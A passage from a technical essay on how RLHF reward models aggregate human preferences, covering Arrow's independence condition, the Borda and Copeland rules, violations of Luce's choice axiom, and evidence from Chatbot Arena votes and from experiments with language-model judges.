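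The two results assume different labels. In Profile 1, the dataset records that 60 per cent of voters prefer blue to red and 100 per cent prefer red to green, so red's larger victory counts for more. If each pair instead has one label, the dataset records only a winner, and all victories count equally. The Borda theorem still applies, but an option's wins are now the number of rivals it beats in the labels. If the labels contain no cycle, the fitted scores reproduce every label.

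If each label is the majority's choice, the fit follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. Nasipuri and colleagues describe Xiao and colleagues' method as a fit of this kind, with a Bradley–Terry loss weighted by which option the majority prefers and no restriction on the reward function. In both colour profiles, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none. The fit therefore ranks blue above red both times, and the reversal disappears.

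However, one evaluator's label may not match the majority. Suppose a different randomly drawn voter labels each of the three pairs in Profile 1. Red always beats green. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, red wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. The fit agrees with the labels whenever there is no cycle, but matching the majority of the whole population requires more, such as majority labels or further assumptions about people's preferences.

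Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This discards information about how divided the annotators were. Fitting to majority choices still violates Arrow's condition, because the Copeland rule always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can satisfy the condition.

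Three voters are enough to show the violation. If they rank the colours red, green, blue; blue, red, green; and green, blue, red, the majorities form a cycle. Each colour beats one rival, and all three tie. If the third voter switches to blue, green, red, then blue beats both rivals and moves above red, even though nobody has changed their ranking of red against blue.

Majority labels may also work less well with a restricted reward function. Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, any rule that depends only on majority preferences sometimes violates unanimity. They designed another rule that satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency in their model. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the option with the best Copeland score among those that some weighted sum can put there without overriding a unanimous preference.

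### A weaker condition that the Borda count satisfies

Whether these violations are a defect depends on whether opinions about green should count when ranking red and blue. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that they sometimes should. He proposes a weaker condition, which restricts a rule only when two things hold for every voter:

- The voter ranks *a* and *b* the same way in both profiles.
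- The voter places the same number of options between *a* and *b* in both profiles.

The rule must then rank *a* and *b* the same way in both. The Borda count satisfies this condition because a voter who prefers *a* to *b*, with *k* options in between, gives *a* exactly *k* + 1 more points than *b*. In Profile 1, the first two voters each give red a lead of two points over blue, and the other three each give blue a lead of one, so red wins by one point. In Profile 2, the first two voters no longer place green between red and blue, and the fifth voter now does. Red's lead is now 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 − 2 = −2, so blue wins by two points. Maskin's condition allows this reversal because the number of options between red and blue has changed on some ballots.

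Maskin defends the extra freedom as a way to account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose an outside observer knows a voter's ranking of three options but otherwise has no reason to expect the voter to value any one option more than the others. If the options' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best is worth 0.75 on average, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.25. The expected difference between red and blue is therefore 0.5 if green lies between them and 0.25 otherwise. Maskin proves that the expected difference is larger with green in between for any distribution that treats the three options alike.

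Maskin agrees that a voting rule should prevent spoilers, which he considers the main reason for Arrow's condition. His example has three candidates in a Republican primary. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump is elected, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If the second group moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. Rubio is not between the other two in that group's ranking before or after the move, so Maskin's condition, like Arrow's, rules out choosing the winner by first places alone.

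Under his definition, a spoiler is an option that changes the result when some voters move it from the bottom of their rankings to the top. Green has a similar effect when some voters move it only to the middle. If everybody ranked green last, blue would beat red by 8 points to 7. If the two voters who prefer red then moved green above blue, the rankings would match Profile 1, and red would win by 7 to 6. The result is the same whether those voters really prefer green to blue or are voting strategically to help red.

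Maskin shows that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies his condition and five others. The first four require the rule to handle every profile, treat voters equally, treat options equally and respond positively when an option rises in somebody's ranking. The fifth requires that if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option also comes first when the groups vote together. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finite numbers of voters. With three candidates, the result depends more on the other requirements. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules that satisfy Maskin's condition and other sensible criteria but are far from the Borda count.

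For reward models, even Maskin's condition applies only to the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. Suppose one of the three voters who rank blue, red, green in Profile 1 switches to green, blue, red. Green is not between red and blue in either ranking, and red still leads blue by one Borda point. But the fitted gap between red and blue shrinks from 0.305 to 0.271 because green now wins more comparisons. This can change how often a chatbot gives each answer, since tuning with a penalty depends on the size of the gap.

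In his argument about strength, Maskin also assumes that the observer has no advance reason to distinguish the options. This is harder to justify when a language model supplies them, because the number of responses ranked between two others depends partly on which responses the model tends to generate, and near-duplicates can inflate it. A wide gap in an annotator's ranking may then reflect the sampling more than the strength of the annotator's preference.

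Supporters and critics of the Borda count also disagree about what kind of answer a chatbot should give. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours widely acceptable responses over those with both strong support and strong opposition, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find it counterintuitive for red to win when 60 per cent of people rank blue first. But in Profile 1, two of the five voters rank blue last and none rank red last.

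The case for Arrow's condition is weakest when annotators are judging the same fact. If they are all estimating which of two answers is more accurate, their comparisons with a third answer are evidence about the first two, and a rule that satisfies Arrow's condition would ignore that evidence. Ge and colleagues accept maximum-likelihood fitting as a way to recover a common truth from noisy judgments, but think conditions such as unanimity are a better guide when people have different values.

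Sparse data also make the condition hard to meet. Annotators never compare most pairs of responses, so a fitting procedure that used only direct comparisons of *a* and *b* would usually have no data for ranking them.

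## Do people's choices obey Luce's axiom, and what happens when they do not?

People's choices often violate Luce's axiom. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) report that empirical studies have documented systematic violations, and that the economist Gérard Debreu anticipated the best-known one in 1960. How much this matters for a reward model depends on the menus that annotators see. Training on single choices from longer menus can give the highest score to a response that most people reject, while training on choices between two responses limits the effect of the violations.

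### Near-duplicates

Debreu's example used two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and a piece by Debussy. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015) remark in *Average choice* that later writers have preferred buses and taxis. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a taxi or a red bus, equally likely to take a taxi or a blue bus, and indifferent to the colour of buses. The commuter is then equally likely to choose either option from any pair, so Luce's formula gives each option a third of the choices when all three are available. Adding a second bus that differs only in colour therefore lowers the taxi's share from a half to a third.

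More plausibly, the commuter still takes the taxi half the time and splits the other half between the two buses. The odds of taking the taxi over the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1 when the blue bus becomes available, which violates the axiom.

Ahn and colleagues connect the example to a jump in Luce's formula, which counts a second bus in full however little it differs from the first. Buses get two-thirds of the choices if their shades differ very slightly, but half if the shades are identical and the menu lists only one kind of bus. A defender of the axiom can resolve this for buses by treating two such buses as one option, but a chatbot's possible responses differ by degrees, and there is no obvious point at which two wordings become the same option.

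In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory called *elimination by aspects* that explains such choices. The chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. If several options remain, the chooser repeats the step with a feature that only some of them have. Suppose the taxi has a feature of weight 100, the buses share a feature of weight 90, and the blue bus has its own feature of weight 9 and the red bus its own of weight 1. The right-hand column shows the results of Luce's formula when its scores are set to match the two comparisons with the taxi.

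| | Elimination by aspects | Luce's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi over blue bus, pair only | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Taxi over red bus, pair only | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Blue bus over red bus, pair only | 0.900 | 0.521 |
| Taxi, from all three | 0.500 | 0.345 |
| Blue bus, from all three | 0.450 | 0.341 |
| Red bus, from all three | 0.050 | 0.314 |

Similarity has two effects here. When all three options are offered, the buses mostly take choices from each other, and the taxi keeps nearly all of its share. When only the buses are offered, the chooser ignores what they have in common and decides by the small difference between them, so the blue bus wins far more often than the comparisons with the taxi would suggest. The second effect breaks the product rule, so it can appear even in data on pairs alone. Bakshi and colleagues call it an old finding and cite experiments and theory going back to 1963.

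A different noise distribution would not remove the second effect. The product rule implies *strong transitivity*, which means that if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, each at least half the time, then *x* beats *z* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Thurstone's model implies it too, as long as the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. In the table, the taxi beats the blue bus 50.3 per cent of the time, and the blue bus beats the red one 90 per cent of the time. The taxi should therefore beat the red bus at least 90 per cent of the time, but it does so only 52.4 per cent of the time.

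*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of real cases that fail strong transitivity but satisfy a moderate version, which roughly uses the smaller rate where the strong version uses the larger. The buses are one such case. Choices that violate the product rule can therefore still be quite orderly, and the paper finds that models with moderate transitivity predict new choices significantly better than models that require less.

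### Attraction and compromise

Debreu's commuter likes each option the same amount throughout. In other cases, a third option seems to change how people judge the first two. The *attraction effect* occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than *a*, but not clearly worse than *b*, draws people towards *a*. For example, an annotator torn between a concise answer and a detailed one might favour the concise one after seeing a clumsy version of it. The *compromise effect* occurs when an option becomes more appealing because a new, more extreme option has put it in the middle. For example, adding a very long answer might make a medium-length one more appealing.

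Either effect violates Luce's axiom if it changes the odds between the original two options. The attraction effect is also opposite to the effect of near-duplicates. Adding a copy that is about as good as the original takes choices from it, but adding a plainly inferior copy may lead people to choose the original more often. It is therefore not safe to correct Luce's formula by assuming that similar options always take choices from each other.

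Bakshi and colleagues credit the attraction effect to a 1982 paper by Huber, Payne and Puto, whose title refers to violations of regularity, the condition that adding options never makes an existing option more likely to be picked. Violating regularity makes the effect a more serious departure from Luce's axiom than Debreu's example. If everybody has a fixed ranking and picks their favourite from the menu, a new option can take supporters from the old ones but cannot add to them. Such a population can therefore produce a 50 per cent share for the taxi and 25 per cent for each bus, but not the attraction effect.

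### Pooling is enough to break the axiom

Luce's axiom can fail for a population even if it holds for each member. For example, a population might consist of two groups of equal size, whose members all choose by Luce's formula. The weights on options *a*, *b* and *c* are 8, 1 and 1 in the first group, and 1, 1 and 8 in the second.

| | First group | Second group | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, when the menu is *a* and *b* | 0.889 | 0.500 | 0.694 |
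| *b*, when the menu is *a* and *b* | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.306 |
| *a*, from all three | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| *b*, from all three | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| *c*, from all three | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.450 |
| Odds of *a* over *b*, pair only | 8.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Odds of *a* over *b*, from all three | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The pooled odds of *a* over *b* nearly double when *c* becomes available, although neither group's odds change. Most of the second group now takes *c*, so the people who still choose *a* or *b* come mainly from the first group, which strongly prefers *a*.

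Comparing pairs would not reveal the problem. The pooled odds of *a* over *b* are 25 to 11, the odds of *b* over *c* are 11 to 25, and the odds of *a* over *c* are even, so the product rule holds and a Bradley–Terry model fits all three pairs exactly. The model predicts that people offered the full menu will pick *b* 18 per cent of the time, but they pick it 10 per cent of the time. Averaging Nadia's and Tom's probabilities broke the product rule, but pooling can also violate the rest of the axiom while the product rule holds.

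Xu and colleagues define a "soft choice model", in which each type of person follows Luce's formula with different rewards and the types are pooled. They wrongly list it among the models that satisfy the axiom. The two groups above form a soft choice model that violates it. Reward-model training also pools annotators, so its data can violate the axiom in the same way.

### Reward models trained on longer menus

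Xu and colleagues asked in 2023 what happens when developers fit Luce's formula to choices that violate it. Their example, which works like the taxi and the two buses, uses "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, Luce's formula with equal scores matches the even split between "dog" and "cat". When "feline" is added, the formula gives each guess a third, but "dog" should keep its half.

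The error becomes harmful when the training data come from the longer menu. Suppose 60 per cent of people want a response of kind A and 40 per cent want one of kind B. The menu contains two responses of kind A, *x* and *x*′, and one of kind B, *y*. People who want kind A split evenly between *x* and *x*′, so the choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A reward model fitted to these choices reproduces the shares exactly by scoring *y* ln(4/3), or about 0.29, above the others, even though 60 per cent of people would rather have either of them. If the menu had contained only *x* and *y*, *x* would have scored about 0.41 higher than *y*.

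Xu and colleagues suggest that turning a choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices might be more robust, but that depends on what the annotator was asked to do. If the annotator only picks a winner and the developer records it as beating each of the other two, *x* beats *y* 3 times for every 4 times *y* beats *x*, and the fit makes the same mistake. Complete rankings work better, because the people who chose *x*′ also reveal that they prefer *x* to *y*. The table assumes that people randomly order responses they like equally.

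| What the reward model is fitted to | Predicted probability of *x* over *y* |
|---|---|
| Separate choices from each pair | 0.60 |
| One choice from all three | 0.43 |
| One choice from all three, recorded as two wins | 0.43 |
| Complete rankings, split into pairs | 0.60 |
| Complete rankings, fitted with Plackett–Luce | 0.67 |

Only the single choices reverse the order. OpenAI's contractors ranked several outputs for each prompt, so their data avoid this failure. Xu and colleagues give an example of data that do not avoid it. Some companies' language models suggest several replies to an employee helping a customer, and the company trains on the one the employee picks.

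Xu and colleagues also work out when the failure occurs if a language model generates the menus. Consider only the menus that contain both kinds of response. An annotator who chose at random would pick the popular kind as often as it appears there. If real annotators pick it less often than that, the fit treats it as worse than average and gives it the lower score. In their simulation the original language model produces the popular kind 80 per cent of the time. The popular kind then gets the higher score only if its supporters exceed these shares of the population:

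| Responses on each menu | Support needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

With two responses, the threshold is 50 per cent whatever the original model produces, because a mixed pair always contains one response of each kind. With longer menus, the threshold rises when the original model produces more of what people want, so a better original model can lead to a worse tuned model. In the simulation, the popular kind had 60 per cent support. The tuned model consistently produced that kind after training on pairs, and the other kind after training on larger menus. In this set-up, the penalty for moving away from the original model becomes negligible as the data grow, so even a small lead in score makes the tuned model consistently produce the higher-scoring kind.

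The same happened with a real reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer in 70 per cent of cases and a concise one in the rest. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, whether the menu held one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Each training set had 800 menus, and the test set had 1,000 new pairs.

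After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of the test pairs. After training on menus of four, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent, worse than guessing. This happened because three GPT-4 answers split 70 per cent of the choices, getting about 23 per cent each, while the only GPT-3.5 answer got 30 per cent. The GPT-4 answers would have needed more than 75 per cent between them for each to beat the GPT-3.5 answer.

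The paper's explanation contains a mistake. In its example, an annotator picks the concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5. According to the paper, the axiom implies that adding two other informative answers to the menu would raise this probability to 2/3. The probability would actually fall to 2/11, because the concise answer has weight 2 and each informative answer has weight 3. The figure of 2/3 comes from a different calculation. If the annotator still picks the concise answer 2/5 of the time from the menu of four, a model fitted to those choices predicts that the annotator would pick it over a single informative answer 2/3 of the time.

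This is an early result from one prompt, with simulated annotators and menus built to contain near-copies. Most annotators see only two responses at a time, and Xu and colleagues state that the failure arises only with larger menus in standard reward learning and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

Two other training methods fail even when trained on pairs of responses. *Inclusive learning* aims to make a language model reflect the spread of opinion, and it treats each response's log-probability as its reward. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of response to another, and there are 10 responses of the popular kind and *m* of the other. Fitting the pairs makes each popular response 1.5 times as probable as each of the others, so the popular responses have a total probability of 15/(15 + *m*). That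 is 60 per cent when *m* is 10, as intended, but 13 per cent when *m* is 100. Xu and colleagues expect a bias towards long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in many more ways than one that takes ten. They prove a similar result for *sequence likelihood calibration*, which also ties rewards directly to the model's probabilities.

### Votes between related chatbots

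Most annotators see pairs, so it matters whether near-duplicates disturb pairwise choices in practice. Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena. Their main dataset has about 1.8 million votes on 129 language models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Each vote compares just two answers, so the data can test only the product rule.

Language models come in families, so the test can use related models as near-duplicates. The researchers labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted a modified Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies the score difference by a factor for each kind of relation before the logistic function turns it into a probability. The factor is fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs, and the other factors should also be 1 if the product rule holds throughout.

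| Relation | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

Votes between related models are more one-sided than their scores predict, as with the two buses. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 per cent to 57 per cent, and a predicted win rate of 70 per cent to 76 per cent. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3 per cent predicted from their results against the same other models.

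The 2025 figures come from a separate release with 53 newer models and about a thirteenth as many usable votes. Together the figures clearly differ from 1, but each is too uncertain to establish much on its own.

A second check, which doesn't require fitting the multipliers, compares each pair's log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by the pair's results against shared opponents. Among unrelated models, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones, so the product rule holds well on average. Among versions of the same model, the direct log-odds were 1.28 times the implied ones.

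Voters may also declare a tie, which they did more often between versions (44 per cent of votes) than between unrelated models (35 per cent). The main figures exclude ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the multipliers shrink to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The finding therefore depends partly on how ties are counted. People often can't say which of two near-copies is better, but when they can, they tend to agree. The multipliers also stayed above 1 when the researchers restricted the votes to English or to programming prompts, gave each model a new score every week, or dropped the weeks after a model's launch.

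We can't tell from the votes why this happens. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their random variation, which cancels in a direct comparison and makes the real difference clearer. In Thurstone's model with correlated normal noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions if unrelated models have none. In the 2025 data, votes were more decisive when wording was similar, and family labels added little information after controlling for that similarity. In the 2024 data, the labels still added information. The other explanation is that the data pool voters who may differ in how much they like features that related models share.

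The consequences for the leaderboard are small. Correcting for family relations moved no model by more than three places and never swapped two versions or sizes of the same model, because about 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models. On held-out votes from 2024, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9 per cent too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. When the researchers froze the correction and applied it to newer models, they could not establish that it improved the predicted odds. A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one would do better to collect votes between the two. About 260 votes would estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points.

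It is uncertain whether the result carries over to reward models. Chatbot Arena scores a language model across all prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Two responses sampled from the same language model are near-copies, so the same effect might appear. Bakshi and colleagues tested for it in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Pairs of summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but on the training portion alone it was 1.02. Among pairs of machine-written summaries, people's judgments were less decisive when the summaries were more similar, the opposite of the pattern in Chatbot Arena. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

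### Menus of three answers

Testing the rest of the axiom requires choosers who face both short and long menus, so Bakshi and colleagues used language models. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four others acted as judges: GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. A judge saw the prompt with two or three anonymous answers and replied with the letter of the one it rated best. The experiment produced 138,400 judgments.

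The main comparison uses two menus of three answers. Both include an answer from a model *S* and one from an unrelated model *T*. On one menu, the third answer comes from a relative of *S*. On the other, it comes from a third lab's model that is about as strong as that relative. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing *T* over *S* are the same on both menus. If near-copies compete mainly with each other, those odds should be higher when *S*'s relative is present.

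The odds were higher for all four judges. On average the log-odds rose by 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.16), which raises the odds by about 11 per cent. The effect is much smaller than in Debreu's extreme case, where three answers are equally good and the judge treats relatives as identical. In that case the odds would double, a rise of 0.69 in log-odds.

Some of even this small shift comes from pooling, here across prompts rather than groups of people. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so a judge's pooled choices could violate the axiom even if the judge obeyed it on every prompt. When odds were compared within prompts, the average rise fell to 0.03, and its interval included zero. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear rise of 0.12 each. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and models of different sizes, the choices moved the other way, with the larger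 relative taking choices from *T*. An attraction effect would also help a relative at the outsider's expense, but the study did not test for one.

Human data on longer menus are scarcer. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people wrote prompts, saw up to four answers from different language models on one screen and rated each from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues treated the highest-rated answer as the choice. Ratings of answers from related models rose and fell together more than ratings of answers from unrelated ones, as the theory of shared noise predicts. But the odds changed clearly for only one related pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, where the log-odds rose by 0.40. There was no clear change for models of different sizes or for different generations from one lab. This evidence is limited, but it is the most direct here on whether people who read chatbot answers violate the full axiom.

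A language model's choice also depends on text outside the menu. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 language models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat or an upgrade than when it framed it as a routine replacement. Framing earlier purchases in a prompt as treats also changed the answer to a later, neutral question.

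That experiment complicates tests of Luce's axiom, though it is not one itself because every menu had two products. If a researcher adds a third answer and also changes the wording of the prompt, a shift in the odds might come from the wording. Asking a judge for several comparisons in one prompt carries a similar risk.

### How many choices a test needs

A study may find no violations only because its sample was too small. Luce recognised this problem in 1959, and Ahn and colleagues report his estimate that a reliable test of the axiom would need several thousand observations. Suppose *a* and *b* are equally popular, and a researcher measures their odds once as a pair and once with a third option. If the third option doubles the odds, as in the bus example, the change reaches two standard errors with about 83 choices from each menu. If it raises the log-odds by 0.10, as in the experiment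 with language-model judges, the researcher needs about 4,000 choices from each menu, which is the same order of magnitude as Luce's estimate.

Luce's axiom is even harder to test when some options are rarely chosen. The test relies on the ratio of two choice frequencies, and if the option in the denominator is rarely chosen, a few more or fewer choices change the ratio a lot. Ahn and colleagues show that the variance of this ratio can be arbitrarily large compared with that of a simple average, however many choices the researcher collects. They propose testing Luce's formula with averages instead when options have numerical attributes such as price and size. Under the formula, if a menu combines two groups of options that don't overlap in these attributes, the average choice from the whole menu must lie between the two groups' averages. To apply this test to chatbot responses, researchers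 would first have to decide which numbers describe a text.

The number of menus also makes the axiom hard to test. Ten responses form 1,013 menus of two or more, and twenty form more than a million. Luce's axiom restricts choices from all of them, but violations could occur in only a few. Bakshi and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Seshadri and Ugander, say that testing the axiom in general takes very large samples. Testing becomes practical when researchers can use theory to predict where the axiom should fail. In Chatbot Arena, the researchers labelled the related models before looking at any votes, so they had to estimate only three multipliers. If they had used a separate multiplier for each of the 2,650 pairs of models, they could not have separated the multipliers from the scores using pairwise votes.

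## Does replacing Bradley–Terry remove the conflict with Arrow's condition?

Replacing the Bradley–Terry model does not remove the conflict if the new procedure still produces one ranking of the responses. Arrow's theorem has no premise about how people make choices or how noisy those choices are. It applies to every procedure that turns any profile of individual rankings into a collective ranking of at least three options. Any such procedure that respects unanimity and has no dictator violates Arrow's condition, whether its scores come from a logistic model, a normal model or no model.

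Replacing Bradley–Terry with another choice model does not remove the conflict, as a majority cycle shows. Under Arrow's condition, the order of red and blue may depend only on how people compare red and blue. Suppose a procedure puts red above blue whenever two-thirds of people prefer red, and treats all other pairs the same way. If two-thirds prefer red to blue, two-thirds prefer blue to green and two-thirds prefer green to red, the procedure must put red above blue, blue above green and green above red. No set of scores can produce that order, whatever formula connects scores to choices.

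*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that Arrow's formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, because Arrow dealt with rankings while RLHF optimises continuous rewards. But continuous rewards also rank the responses, and Arrow's theorem applies to that ranking.

### Where real training departs from the premises

A better reason for caution is that developers train on a random sample of comparisons. An aggregation rule gives one result for each profile, but two training runs on the same population can rank responses differently. Arrow's theorem then applies only to the ranking that training approaches as the data grow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, which fairly describes their bearing on any single trained model.

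Giving up one of Arrow's other conditions can remove the conflict. If a developer lets one person settle every comparison, that person is a dictator, and an unrestricted fit copies their ranking. If the developer could be sure that the pooled frequencies obey the product rule, the procedure would not need to handle every profile. Reward functions of limited form can fail unanimity, but that does not remove the conflict, because they can also violate Arrow's independence condition.

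Arrow's voters submit only rankings, but asking people how strongly they prefer one option to another does not automatically avoid his theorem either. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, report that Kalai and Schmeidler extended the theorem in 1977 to people who compare lotteries by expected utility, if there are at least four options. These utilities have no common unit across people. Averaging Nadia's and Tom's scores avoided the conflict because their choice probabilities put the scores on the same scale.

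### Replacements for the single Bradley–Terry score

| Replacement | Does it relax Luce's axiom? | Does it end in one ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise with one score per response | Yes | Yes |
| A distribution of scores for each response | Yes, in general | Yes, once the developer reduces each distribution to one number |
| A separate reward model for each group | Yes, for the pooled choices | Only if the developer combines the groups' scores |
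| A model of pairs | It drops the product rule | Not by itself |

Normal noise changes the predictions only slightly. In Profile 1 from the discussion of the Borda count, two voters rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Profile 2 differs only in where some of them rank green. Fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, a normal-noise model gives red a 0.586 chance of beating blue in Profile 1 and a 0.324 chance in Profile 2, compared with 0.576 and 0.331 under Bradley–Terry. The order of red and blue still reverses, although the fit no longer matches the Borda count exactly, since it predicts 1.42 wins per voter for red in Profile 1 instead of 1.4.

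The same applies to any model that turns a difference between two scores into a probability through an increasing function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) objects that all such models impose a transitivity that people's feedback may not have. Changing the training loss also keeps the single score. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du design losses that imitate other voting rules, including the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Developers can choose which rule to approximate, but the Copeland and Kemeny rules both satisfy Arrow's other premises and so violate his condition.

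### Distributions and groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) studied "hidden context", meaning whatever affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is. Pooling over hidden context can give very different results from adding up people's utilities, according to Dong and colleagues' summary of the work. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a different approach, *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response.

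Such a model can represent preferences that no single score can. The next table adapts Brandl and Brandt's example of the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

| Response | Possible scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always 2 | 2.0 |
| Second | 4 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 1.6 |
| Third | 3 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1.8 |

If we draw the scores independently, the first response beats the second 60 per cent of the time, and the third beats the first 60 per cent of the time. The second beats the third 40 per cent of the time, loses 36 per cent of the time and ties otherwise, so the three responses form a cycle. But to tune a language model in the usual way, a developer needs one number for each response. Ranking by average score puts the first response on top, then the third, then the second. A cautious developer might use a low estimate from each distribution instead,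 but this also produces a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Later work often trains several reward models. According to Halpern and colleagues, this work typically groups annotators by demographics or apparent preferences and fits a reward model to each group. The groups' pooled choices can violate Luce's axiom even if each group's choices satisfy it, so a mixture of reward models can fit choices that a single set of scores cannot.

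Whether Arrow's condition holds depends on how the developer uses the groups' scores. Suppose the developer rescales each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. One group gives red 2, blue 1 and green 1, which become 1, 0 and 0. The other group's rescaled scores are 1/3 for red, 1 for blue and 0 for green. Red wins by 4/3 to 1. If the first group then lowers green to 0, its rescaled scores become 1, 1/2 and 0, and blue wins by 3/2 to 4/3, even though the group's original scores for red and blue have not changed. Brandl and Brandt use these rescaled numbers to show that adding up normalised utilities violates Arrow's condition. Ranking responses by their score in the least satisfied group would also produce one ranking and violate the condition.

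A developer can avoid a collective ranking by drawing a group at random for each answer, or by letting users choose the model that suits them. Drawing a group works like random dictatorship, with groups in place of voters. But each group's reward model still pools its members' comparisons, so the conflict can return inside the group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that such approaches change the electorate without resolving the problems of aggregation. Full personalisation leaves nothing to aggregate in principle, but Halpern and colleagues explain that each user supplies so little data that developers build everyone's reward from shared components, which other people's comparisons help to determine.

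Finding the groups also takes more than ordinary preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states that developers need rankings of three or more responses to identify types of annotator. Halpern and colleagues report a weaker requirement. They find that one comparison per annotator is not enough, but two per annotator can reveal the distribution of types under mild assumptions about its structure.

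### Modelling pairs directly

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops the score. Its *preference model* takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start with a language model prompted to compare two answers, then train it on human comparisons. The product rule no longer constrains the predictions, so they can form cycles. Luce's axiom itself imposes no restrictions when every menu is a pair.

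A preference model that estimates each pair separately satisfies Arrow's condition in the same way as majority voting. Its prediction for red against blue depends only on comparisons of red and blue, but its predictions for all pairs may not form a ranking. A neural network satisfies the condition less strictly, because comparisons with green also adjust the parameters it uses for red and blue. Munos and colleagues still expect a preference model to depend much less than a reward model on which responses the developers sampled, since it never scores a response against an implicit average of the others.

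It is unclear how often cycles occur among real responses. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Liu and co-authors that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. That cannot hold for every population and set of responses. With three responses and all six rankings equally likely, the probability approaches about 9 per cent as annotators are added. If the population's majorities form a clear ranking, a larger sample makes a cycle less likely.

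A developer still has to turn pairwise predictions into a policy, which is a language model's distribution over responses. Scoring each response by how often it beats a fixed set of other responses produces a ranking again, in the form of a weighted Borda count.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A *maximal lottery* avoids fixed rivals. Write *M*(*a*, *b*) for the majority margin, the number of voters who prefer *a* to *b* minus the number who prefer *b* to *a*. A lottery *p* assigns each option a probability. It is maximal if, for every other lottery *q*,

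> the sum of *p*(*a*) × *q*(*b*) × *M*(*a*, *b*) over all options *a* and *b* is at least zero.

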